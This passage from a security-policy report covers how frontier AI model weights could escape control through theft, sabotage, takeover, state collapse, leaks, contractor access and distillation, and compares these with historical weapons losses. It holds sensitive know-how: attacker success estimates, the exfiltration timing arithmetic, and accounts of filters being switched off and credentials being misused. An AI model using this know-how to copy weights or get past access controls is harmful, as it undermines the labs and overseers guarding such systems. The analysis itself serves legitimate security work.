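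Even the much milder intervention of June 2026 involved some confusion of this kind. The Cairo Review says cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision. In a seizure, the same parties would have to settle who can approve a transfer, shut down a server or revoke an account.

A takeover could also drive staff away. Work on classified systems normally requires a security clearance, which can take months to get and is generally open only to US citizens, so many of the foreign engineers excluded for a few weeks in June might have to leave for good. Others might resign in protest. Before the June order, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and some employees who supported that refusal would presumably not want to work for a Pentagon-controlled lab.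 Writing about China, The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised lab with privileged access to the state's computers could still fall behind if its best researchers left.

Most employees who left would probably take their knowledge to another established company. The greater danger is that an angry employee copies something before leaving. OpenAI's staff revolt in November 2023 is only limited evidence of this risk, because the employees were threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, not to leak the company's models.

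### What governments can add

The best argument for government involvement is that a company can't match the intelligence service of a major state. A government can track foreign agents, check employees against classified records and warn a lab about a planned theft, most of which a private firm can't lawfully do. It can also pay for guards and secure buildings when a lab is short of cash. Insurance Journal reports that in June 2026 Washington was increasingly concerned about insider threats, and that Senator Jim Banks had asked officials how the country could protect model weights from theft by China.

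The events of that month give this argument mixed support. If the concerns about the South Korean partner were well founded, officials had spotted a risk that Anthropic had missed. But Anthropic says the letter of 12 June gave no details of the government's concern, so the company couldn't have used what officials knew to improve its defences. Classified warnings help only if someone at the lab is cleared to receive them, ideally before a crisis. The government would also have to protect its own copies, and government agencies have lost hacking tools before.

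Most of this help doesn't require a takeover. A lab can accept warnings, staff vetting and money for security while its own engineers continue to run its systems. The case for a takeover is stronger if the lab won't or can no longer protect a dangerous model. Even then, officials would need some of the lab's engineers, so removing them all at once would be risky.

### Sabotage of a rival's project

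A closer relationship with the government might also make a lab a more tempting target. The Cairo Review argues that as Washington tightens its controls, China has more reason to regard American labs as part of a national security project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this sort of rivalry. It argues that if a state raced to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would have a reason to stop the project. The state could dominate them if it kept control of the system, and every country would be in danger if it didn't.

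Rivals could disable a state's bid for AI dominance fairly cheaply, according to the paper, while defence would be slow and expensive. Burying a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. A state that understood this might not attempt such a bid, because it would expect rivals to disable it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

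Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder of possible attacks. They focus mainly on stopping a project, so the effects on custody in the last column of this table are inferences.

| Step | Examples | Possible effect on custody of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on staff messages, devices and buildings | The spies may obtain passwords that let them copy the weights later |
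| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, spoiling training runs, making chips fail | Theft gives another state a copy, and an insider who can alter weights may be able to copy them |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code | The weights probably survive in backups, but repairs may require new staff and temporary access |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | The attack destroys some copies and may leave intact drives in an unguarded building |
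| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening other assets | The lab may move its weights in a hurry, possibly abroad |

Stealing a rival's weights doesn't stop the rival, who still has the original. It creates another copy, so the model's security also depends on how well the thief protects it. Theft also fits poorly with the paper's nonproliferation argument for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Destroying every copy of the weights could make misuse less likely. But a lab that feared such an attack would have good reason to keep backups in several places, and more copies make theft harder to prevent. Building data centres far from cities, as the paper advises, would protect civilians, but it wouldn't resolve this conflict between guarding against destruction and guarding against theft.

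Deterrence could weaken control even if no one carried out an attack. To make its threat believable, a state has to recruit insiders, find software flaws and possibly plant code in a rival's systems. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states expand their ability to launch such cyberattacks, and claim that spying on most AI companies takes only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. A recruited insider might sell the same access to someone else, and criminals could discover a backdoor left by a foreign agency.

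There is little direct evidence on how states would behave. The paper compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, malicious software that aimed to disrupt Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. It showed that a state can damage a closely guarded project without bombing it. But a model's weights, unlike a centrifuge, can be copied onto a portable drive, so the comparison is of little use in predicting what would happen to them.

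### When the state itself breaks down

No country with a leading lab has collapsed since these models appeared. Collapsing states have lost control of weapons, but data centres differ from arsenals, and what happens to a model depends a good deal on where its copies are.

A lab's own country may be stable while the government collapses in another country where it has a data centre. This possibility matters more as labs expand abroad. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI announced plans for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. After such a collapse, a lab would still have undisputed authority over its model, but the local police might stop protecting the site and the guards might stop getting paid. Staff at headquarters could revoke passwords and erase the weights remotely while the network still worked. If the drives were encrypted and the keys were elsewhere, looters couldn't read the stolen drives.

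A group that seized the data centre while it was running would be more dangerous. Servers normally have to decrypt weights to use them, so the group might be able to copy the decrypted weights with local engineers' help. It would also have the chips to run the model, at least until the power or cooling failed. The lab might have weeks to act in a slow collapse but only hours in a coup. Erasing the weights early would be safer, but it would cut off local customers during an emergency, and managers might wait too long, hoping order would return.

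The breakdown of the lab's own state would be worse, because several protections could fail together. Courts might be unable to settle who owned the lab, police might not respond to a break-in, and the banks that handle its payroll might close. Rival factions might both want the model. The lab could try to move its weights to a friendly country, but this would create another copy and give the host government some power over it. If export controls covered the weights, the lab would also need a licence to move them legally, and its government might no longer be able to issue one.

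A rich country is more likely to experience a few weeks of disrupted or disputed government than a complete collapse. During the American government shutdown that began in October 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies defend against cyberattacks, planned to keep only about a third of its staff at work. A lab with its own guards, cash reserves and encryption keys could probably keep its model secure during a period like that. This would be harder if the government had already moved the weights into a state facility, because the model's security would then depend on the failing institution.

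## How could a model reach people who would misuse it?

A bankruptcy, a takeover or a coup leads to misuse only if something reaches a harmful actor, such as the weights, access to a model that stays on the lab's machines, or knowledge that helps someone build a similar model. The lab can't recall a copied file, but it can cut off a user's access in minutes if someone is there to do it. It also can't take back what a former employee knows, although knowledge is slower to use because whoever has it still has to train a model.

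| Route | What moves | Can the lab revoke it? | How failure makes it likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by an outsider | Weights | No | Fewer people watch the systems or fix known flaws |
| Theft by an employee | Weights | No | Staff are angry, unpaid or about to leave |
| Leak by an authorised recipient | Weights | No | Hurried transfers give copies to more organisations |
| Sale | Weights, often with internal records | Rarely, because the buyer can keep a copy | The lab or its creditors need cash quickly |
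| Deliberate publication | Weights | No | Owners or staff may see little reason left for secrecy |
| Misuse of a contractor's access | Access | Yes, except for answers the user already has | Accounts stay open after the work ends |
| Departing staff | Knowledge | No, though contracts and trade secret law deter some uses | Many people leave at once |
| Distillation | Knowledge, in the form of the model's answers | The lab can close accounts but can't recover the answers | A lab short of money may turn away fewer suspicious customers |

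These routes can combine, for example when an outsider bribes an employee to copy a file.

### RAND's scale of attackers

Most discussion of weight theft uses RAND's five-step scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). To develop it, the researchers interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 attack methods, from bribery to armed break-ins, and looked for evidence that each had worked against real organisations. The experts then estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each method, and revised their estimates over several rounds of feedback and at workshops.

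The study sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC) by the people, time and money behind an operation. Each of its five security levels (SL) describes a system that can probably stop attackers in the corresponding class.

| Attacker class | Roughly equivalent to | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
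| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with fewer resources but existing access | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's legal cover and infrastructure | SL4 |
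| OC5, the top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | SL5 |

The gap between SL3 and SL4 matters most because a lab at SL3 can probably stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee, but not a routine operation by a major intelligence service. The leading states can mount more than 100 such operations a year. Nevo and colleagues define SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that someone "could plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority state operations.

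Employees are in the same class as criminal gangs because defending against them takes a similar investment. An employee may know little about hacking but doesn't have to break in. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. They gave a gang a 60–80% chance of making progress towards the weights through bribery, and at most a 20% chance of getting its own candidate hired. They put the chance of getting a candidate hired above 80% for a state's top-priority operation.

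The experts gave these percentages for an average technology company with only basic security, not for OpenAI or Anthropic, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights. The percentages are therefore probably too high for a well-guarded lab, but they may be more accurate for a lab that has lost most of its security team.

One of the 38 methods is to find an extra copy of the data in a less secure place. The experts put the chance of success at 40–60% for the most capable criminals or insiders and above 80% for both classes of state attacker. A bankruptcy sale, a government takeover or a fear of sabotage can each lead to more copies, so this may be the most direct way institutional failure helps a thief. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. In 2024 the leading companies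 hadn't fully done either, although the researchers thought most of their urgent recommendations were achievable within about a year.

The estimates are least certain for the most dangerous attackers. The experts disagreed much more about states than about amateurs, and many of those with national security experience said the vast majority of advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. A count of publicly known attacks would therefore understate the danger. The study also mostly assumes the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. A lab is harder to protect if its own government, or a faction in a collapsing state, is willing to use spies or soldiers against it.

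### How secure are the leading labs?

In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to Proto Thema. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters couldn't independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

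Anthropic had already admitted much the same in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the 186-page document, the company designs its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers. This fits a rating slightly below level 3, since RAND's third level is supposed to cover insiders as well as criminals. The admission is also better evidence than the anonymous assessments, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

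In response to the newspaper's findings, Anthropic said that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security that required cooperation with government, and that advanced state threats called for more investment. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports that Anthropic also said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers. Those steps can set back a company competing with others, though they don't show what level of security it will reach.

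Reaching a higher level of security would probably slow the labs down further. Rosen said they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive material. She also wanted the government to give the labs classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Nevo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the measures needed against the most capable states might take five years to develop and install. They did not think it was feasible at the time to protect a model connected to the internet from such attackers.

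Anthropic expects protecting models from theft to get harder. Labs are adding computers from many suppliers, some with weaker security than others, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, gave thieves another motive when it warned that AI companies' undisclosed discoveries threatened existing encryption, although US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

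All these ratings describe companies with money and full security teams. RAND's level 2 requires qualified security staff to be available at all times, and level 3 adds continuous monitoring and very frequent software updates. A lab that stopped paying those staff could therefore drop below level 2 even if its settings stayed the same.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. There seems to have been no confirmed case in the following year either, and Ynet notes that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. The lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that nobody has used stolen weights openly, but much weaker evidence that nobody has them, because state operations rarely become public.

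### How long would a copy take?

A model's large size helps its defenders somewhat, because a thief has to go unnoticed while copying it. The example model's 1.05-terabyte file contains 8.4 trillion bits. Copying it would take 2 hours 20 minutes over a connection that carries 1 gigabit, or a billion bits, per second, and nearly 10 days at 10 megabits per second.

Such a limit is practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a connection of 10 megabits per second can carry about 200 of them per second. A large service sending 10,000 such answers per second would need about 480 megabits per second, and at that speed the whole weights file could leave in under five hours. It therefore makes sense for a busy lab to limit each group of machines separately instead of setting one generous limit for all of them.

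Nevo and colleagues recommended physical limits of this kind in 2024. Anthropic now restricts outgoing bandwidth and requires two people to approve access to the weights, according to ai.rud.is. The August risk report lists these among ten controls but withholds the caveats on six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work. OpenAI similarly protects its weights by blocking every internet connection it hasn't specifically approved, according to Babel's *FT*, a summary of a 2025 Financial Times article.

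A limit on outgoing traffic gives a lab time to notice a theft, but someone still has to respond to the alarm. If the security staff have left, a theft that takes ten days may be no easier to stop than one that takes two hours. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. And a failing lab might have to lift the limit to transfer the weights to a buyer or government agency that wants them on its own machines and is unlikely to wait ten days. Until the lab restores the limit, a thief on the same network may also be able to copy the weights faster.

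### When the holder passes on the weights

A model can get out without being stolen if an organisation with a legitimate copy leaks it. Nevo and colleagues count at least one leak, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time. The clearer case is Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023 after the company had shared it with researchers. The original developer usually can't tell how well a recipient guards its copy, and a contract lets it sue the recipient after a leak but doesn't undo the leak. This risk grows when a lab in trouble licenses its model to several companies to raise money quickly, or sends copies to a partner for safekeeping.

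A sale can give the weights to someone who would misuse them, even if every copy is secure and the buyer pays a fair price. In bankruptcy, a judge supervises the sale, and a foreign buyer may face a security review. An employee who sells a stolen copy avoids both. A lab's managers might also rush through a private sale before filing for bankruptcy, when no judge is supervising them. Creditors could challenge the sale later, but by then the buyer would have had the weights for months.

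Deliberately publishing a model has the widest reach because it makes the model available to every harmful actor at once. Healthy companies do it for commercial reasons, as Mistral did with Large 4. At a failing lab, the founders might want their work to survive, or the staff might rather give the model to everyone than let a government or an unpopular buyer have it. Creditors would object if the weights were still worth money, but probably not if the model were old and had no buyers.

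### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In the best-known case of outsiders reaching a restricted model, they gained access without obtaining its weights. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners, but a small group of unauthorised people started using it the same day. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they belonged to a private Discord channel and used the credentials of a member who did contract work for Anthropic. Information from an earlier breach at a different supplier, Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models, helped them find the model.

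The group apparently did nothing harmful. It asked Mythos for simple things such as basic websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* interprets this as an attempt to avoid attention. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. In a statement quoted by VKTR, Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its own systems were affected.

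Anthropic's August risk report appears to describe the same case, although some details differ. In this version, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which the contractors could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. It found that nobody had accessed any weights or customer data.

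Ninety minutes is a good response time, and it was possible because the model was still on machines Anthropic could control. The two weeks are more worrying. If the group had wanted to attack someone, it could have used that time to collect working attack code, which it would have kept after losing the key.

The risk report also describes how contractors with authorised access, working through companies that supplied Anthropic with human feedback, used its models from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the document. About 50,000 people took part, and only the suppliers had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so nobody noticed for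 eleven months. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 conversations, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse. That is reassuring about these contractors, but the search couldn't cover conversations that Anthropic had deleted.

Customers can also lose control of their access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group, who stole a target's API keys for AI services from the target's software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic found that these and other hackers had used its less powerful models, and saw no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos.

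In each of these cases, Anthropic was still able to investigate and close the gap. A lab in crisis might take much longer, especially if the employee who managed a supplier's accounts had left. Suppliers might also become less careful, since a data-labelling company that hasn't been paid for three months has little reason to spend money protecting its client's passwords.

### Departing staff

A model's weights are far too large to memorise, but staff can remember some of the knowledge needed to build a similar model. Nevo and colleagues note that an engineer can memorise a model's architecture, the design of its network, and take that knowledge out of the building. Many employees need to know the design for their work, so a lab can't restrict it as tightly as the weights. Former staff may also remember which training methods failed, and this could save a competitor months of expensive experiments.

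Rivals pay a great deal for this knowledge. Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that in 2025 Meta offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of at least $100 million. OpenAI had already begun to restrict what its staff knew about one another's work. While it was developing its o1 model, employees on the project had to check that a colleague also belonged to it before discussing it in a shared office. A rule like this limits how much any one person can take to a competitor, but it is hard to maintain in a collapsing lab because the remaining employees have to take over projects they weren't supposed to know about.

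Misuse is more likely if some people who leave a failed lab can't find work at another established company, or if a hostile government makes them a better offer. Even then, their new employer needs enough chips and data to train a model. Hiring former lab staff therefore helps a state or a rich company far more than a small criminal group.

An employee can also collect a lab's knowledge without resigning. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms. SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that he was arrested and that OpenAI dismissed him. The charge is unproven, and OpenAI hasn't reported any theft of weights in connection with it. A recorder in a meeting room would capture conversations rather than model files, but conversations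 about security could help someone plan a theft. The case is also a reminder that RAND's warnings about insiders apply to people who have already passed a company's checks.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. The copier sends the stronger model a large number of questions or tasks, saves its answers, and trains a weaker model to respond in the same way. The trained model may be good at the tasks the copier asked about and much worse at others, and its weights are not a copy of the original's. Many developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it.

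In 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, which means training a model on their outputs. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million interactions with Claude between May and July 2026 to people linked to Alibaba, who it said were trying to improve Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic called it the largest illicit distillation attack so far. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their own users' conversations to Claude without telling those users. These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, and it has a commercial interest in them.

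The number of interactions doesn't measure how much Alibaba gained. Anthropic's risk report counts an attack as successful only if the copier collects roughly 10,000 or more conversations and uses them to make a model measurably better at high-risk tasks in coding, hacking or biology. The Alibaba campaign was far above that size, though an interaction may be shorter than a conversation. Its size doesn't establish whether Qwen became better at hacking as a result. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved the Fable or Mythos class of models, so most of the copying it detected was of less capable systems.

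In 2024, RAND's experts rated distillation as fairly difficult. They gave a crime syndicate or a standard state operation a 20–40% chance of success and a top-priority state operation 40–60%, but warned that this could change quickly. These estimates were for reproducing a frontier model. Copying a few useful abilities is much easier and may be all a harmful actor needs.

Labs can make their models' outputs less useful for training other models. Training on a model's step-by-step reasoning improves another model more than training on its final answers, so Anthropic shows users a summary of the reasoning. For Fable 5, it also has a smaller model rewrite the notes Claude produces between steps of a long task. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on conversations from its own service and measured how much they improved. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking,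 but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get round them.

Institutional failure can make distillation easier or harder, depending on whether the lab keeps its service running. A struggling lab that needs revenue may be reluctant to close an account that sends a million paid requests a day, and it may have fewer people looking for suspicious patterns. If the lab shuts down the service, the copier can learn nothing more from the model because distillation requires its answers, but the idle weights may be easier to steal.

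As labs strengthen their defences against distillation by checking customers more carefully and revealing less of their models' reasoning, Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive. A lab that tightened access to its public service while cutting the team that guards its servers could push a determined state towards stealing the weights, the one kind of loss the lab can't reverse.

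## What followed when states lost control of weapons?

Several states have collapsed or lost control of their territory while they held large stocks of weapons, though none has collapsed while it held a leading AI model. The table describes five of these cases. They aren't a random sample, because researchers rarely study collapses after which all the weapons stayed secure.

| Case | What failed | Known losses | Who obtained them | Time until harm | Where the harm fell |
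|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1991 | The state, then pay and guarding at weapons institutes | About 19 kg of uranium and plutonium in 13 confirmed cases, and no known warheads | Mostly amateur thieves, then the police. About 2 kg is still missing | No known attack | Nowhere known |
| Albania, 1997 | Pyramid schemes, then public order | About 550,000 weapons and 839 million rounds | Citizens, gangs and smugglers | Immediate at home, about a year abroad | Albania, Kosovo, Macedonia |
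| Iraq, 2003 | The government, after an invasion | About 340 tonnes of explosives at one site, and an unknown amount elsewhere | Looters and insurgents, though nobody has traced the explosives from that site | Months | Mainly Iraq |
| Libya, 2011 | The government, in a civil war | No reliable total | Militias, and fighters returning to Mali | About three months after the regime fell | Libya, Mali and the wider Sahel |
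| Afghanistan, 2021 | The government | Equipment worth about $7 billion, biometric devices and personnel records | The Taliban, then some militants in Pakistan | Weeks to months | Afghanistan and Pakistan |

### Soviet uranium and plutonium

*Doomed to Cooperate* (Hecker, 2017) reports that the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, over a million kilograms of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and hundreds of thousands of nuclear workers. Two weeks before the country dissolved in December 1991, the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their weapons, as many as 250 might escape. Allison (2021), in *Good News from the Russian Front*, calls this a prediction, although the number was only an illustration. He writes that thirty years later, nobody had found any of the weapons outside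 Russian control.

Thieves did take some of the material. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Fissile Material Trafficking in the Newly Independent States (NIS) 1991-2001* (2001) lists 13 confirmed cases involving more than a tiny amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% U-235). Authorities recovered the material in 12 of the cases, including five in which it had already left the former Soviet Union. The listed amounts total about 19 kilograms, or roughly 0.002% of the stockpile. Altogether, the uranium contained 10 to 11 kilograms of U-235, less than half the 25 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses as a rough measure of what one bomb requires.

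Most of the early thieves were employees who acted alone because they were poor. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a technician at the Luch institute in Podolsk, stole 1.5 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium over about five months. He took 25 to 30 grams at a time, too little to show up in the institute's accounts, so he must have done it at least 50 times. Police caught him at a railway station during an unrelated investigation (Potter and Sokova, 2002, *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*). In November 1993, thieves at the Sevmorput naval shipyard took 4.5 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The authorities recovered it the following June, after a suspect's brother asked a colleague to help find a buyer and the colleague reported him. After one theft in this period, a prosecutor concluded that "potatoes were guarded better", according to the Foreign Service Journal (2007).

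The thieves struggled most with finding a buyer. They tried to sell the material themselves or through middlemen who were no better at selling it, and in most cases the buyer was an undercover police officer or intelligence agent. Potter and Sokova's evidence covers failed sales better than successful ones, because a thief who found a real buyer would probably not appear in their table.

The only confirmed loss of material that was never recovered happened during a war. An institute in Sukhumi, in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia, recorded about 2 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium in 1992. Fighting then closed the site. When Russian inspectors returned in 1997, they found the institute abandoned and the uranium gone, and nobody knows when it disappeared. At another institute in Georgia that had also lost state protection, scientists stayed and took turns guarding 10 kilograms of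 uranium with sticks and garden rakes, according to the Foreign Service Journal.

The official count may be much too low. Russian officials have given figures ranging from no thefts of weapons-usable material to 52 thefts of nuclear material, and in 2002 Georgia still hadn't reported the Sukhumi loss to the IAEA's trafficking database. Potter and Sokova also describe a plot by employees at a nuclear site in the Chelyabinsk region to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, almost as much as the total from all confirmed cases. Russia's security service says it stopped them in 1998 before they removed anything.

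Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental group, cites researchers at Stanford who counted 40 kilograms of Russian-origin uranium and plutonium seized worldwide since 1991. They estimated that authorities recover only 30–40% of what thieves take. If both figures are right, thieves took 100 to 133 kilograms, of which 60 to 93 are still missing. That could be enough for several bombs if it were all highly enriched, but the recovery rate is only an estimate, because nobody can observe it directly. There is much better evidence that no stolen material has been used in a nuclear explosion than that none has reached someone who wanted to cause one.

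### Soviet weapons scientists

Western governments also feared that unpaid scientists would sell their knowledge. By one estimate, between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists worked in Soviet institutes when the country collapsed. Many then lost their state-funded work or much of their pay. Vladimir Nechai, the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself in 1996 because his staff had gone unpaid for more than five months and he couldn't fix the problem, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region.

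The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up a science centre in Moscow that would pay weapons scientists to do peaceful research. A second centre followed in Ukraine. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, explains how the centres worked. A team of scientists proposed a project, such as a cancer drug or a reactor safety study, and their government certified that the senior members had weapons experience. American officials checked the proposal for scientific merit and possible military uses. They generally wanted former senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of the team. The centre then paid each scientist directly. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

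The centres reached only a minority of the experts. About 6,500 senior scientists, between 9% and 22% of the estimated total, worked on American-funded projects in 2000. Three-quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on them, and the auditors had no right to ask what they did for the rest of the year. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal. This was a serious gap, since GAO's *Biological Weapons* reported as many as 15,000 underpaid scientists and researchers in the former Soviet biological weapons institutes, which also held large collections of dangerous pathogens.

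A separate US Energy Department programme had trouble finding the right people. Bellona (2008) reports that auditors examined a sample of its projects and found that more than half of the 6,450 scientists paid through them had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction.

The best evidence on whether grants changed scientists' intentions comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005), which surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture by Deborah Ball, puts the share at 12% among scientists who had received Western grants and 25% among those who hadn't. Half of the sample had received such grants, so these figures imply an overall share of 18.5%, but the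 summary gives 21% and doesn't explain the difference.

The scientists in the survey didn't receive grants at random. Those who won them may already have been less interested in moving to a hostile state, perhaps because they had more Western contacts or better prospects at home. Ball and Gerber's conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, reports that Russian grants didn't reduce scientists' willingness to go. This suggests that the result for Western grants didn't arise only because successful scientists prefer to stay, but Western contacts may still have influenced it.

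The survey also missed the people who mattered most for nuclear weapons, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. Scientists in the sample who had done weapons-related work were no more or less willing to leave than the others, but this may not be true of bomb designers in closed cities. According to a White House review of the programme, Ball carried out the survey under contract to the State Department office that managed American policy on the science centres and so had an interest in a favourable result.

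Being willing to consider a job is also different from taking it. Tens of thousands of Russian weapons workers had left their laboratories by 2000, but few had sold secrets, according to the National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000). Most who left presumably went into business, emigrated to friendly countries or found other work. The survey's 20% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of scientists who would have taken such a job, although a weapons programme might need only a handful.

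### How much credit does the aid deserve?

The science centres were part of a larger American effort. In November 1991 Congress approved a proposal by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to spend up to $400 million of the defence budget helping the Soviet Union and its successors transport, safeguard and destroy their weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* describes how this emergency measure grew into programmes across several departments. Allison puts total spending over three decades at more than $20 billion.

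By May 2013 the Nunn–Lugar programme had helped deactivate 7,616 of about 13,300 warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This mattered for the balance between the two countries, but warheads on guarded missiles were not the easiest to steal. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) also lists work more closely related to theft, including security improvements at 24 nuclear weapons storage sites and support for 616 train shipments of warheads.

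Allison gives the Nunn-Lugar programme much of the credit for the good outcome. Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, emphasises cooperation between American and Russian weapons laboratories, whose scientists first did research together and then used the trust they had built to improve security. Allison was an assistant defence secretary under President Clinton and Hecker directed the Los Alamos laboratory, so both know a great deal about what happened but also have reason to judge these efforts favourably.

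The timing suggests that Russians deserve much of the credit for the first few years. The Russian military had brought the short-range nuclear weapons back from the other republics by mid-1992, before Congress's money had paid for much. The science centres didn't fund any projects until 1994, two years after Smirnov's thefts. Meanwhile, the weapons stayed under military guard, and most of the experts stayed loyal despite strong financial reasons to leave. CISAC's *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe* reports Hecker's view that Russian scientists acted responsibly because they understood what a single bomb could do. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper from the same survey, found this sense of duty weaker among younger scientists.

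Russia's economic recovery also helped. In 2007 a senior official at its atomic energy agency told GAO that the Energy Department's programme was no longer relevant, because the economy was strong and the scientists no longer posed a risk. He may have wanted foreign inspectors gone, but regular pay from an employer would plausibly do more to reduce that risk than a part-time grant. The aid probably made a safe outcome more likely, especially from the mid-1990s, when Russia was still poor and the money had started to arrive. Nobody can say how many thefts it prevented, because there is no similar collapse without aid to compare it with.

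### Albania's rifles

Albania's losses were much larger and more visible. In early 1997, several pyramid schemes that had taken in a large part of the population's savings collapsed, and riots spread until the army and police lost control of much of the country. Crowds then broke into the depots where the Communist government had stored weapons for a national uprising against invaders. They took 549,775 weapons and more than 839 million rounds of ammunition, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. *Ready or Not* (Hvidemose, Istrefi and colleagues, 2009) gives a figure of 524,226 weapons.

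The first harm occurred at the depots. GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, lists several explosions at Albanian military sites that year, including one at Qafë Shtama that killed 23 people. Armed gangs made the unrest much deadlier.

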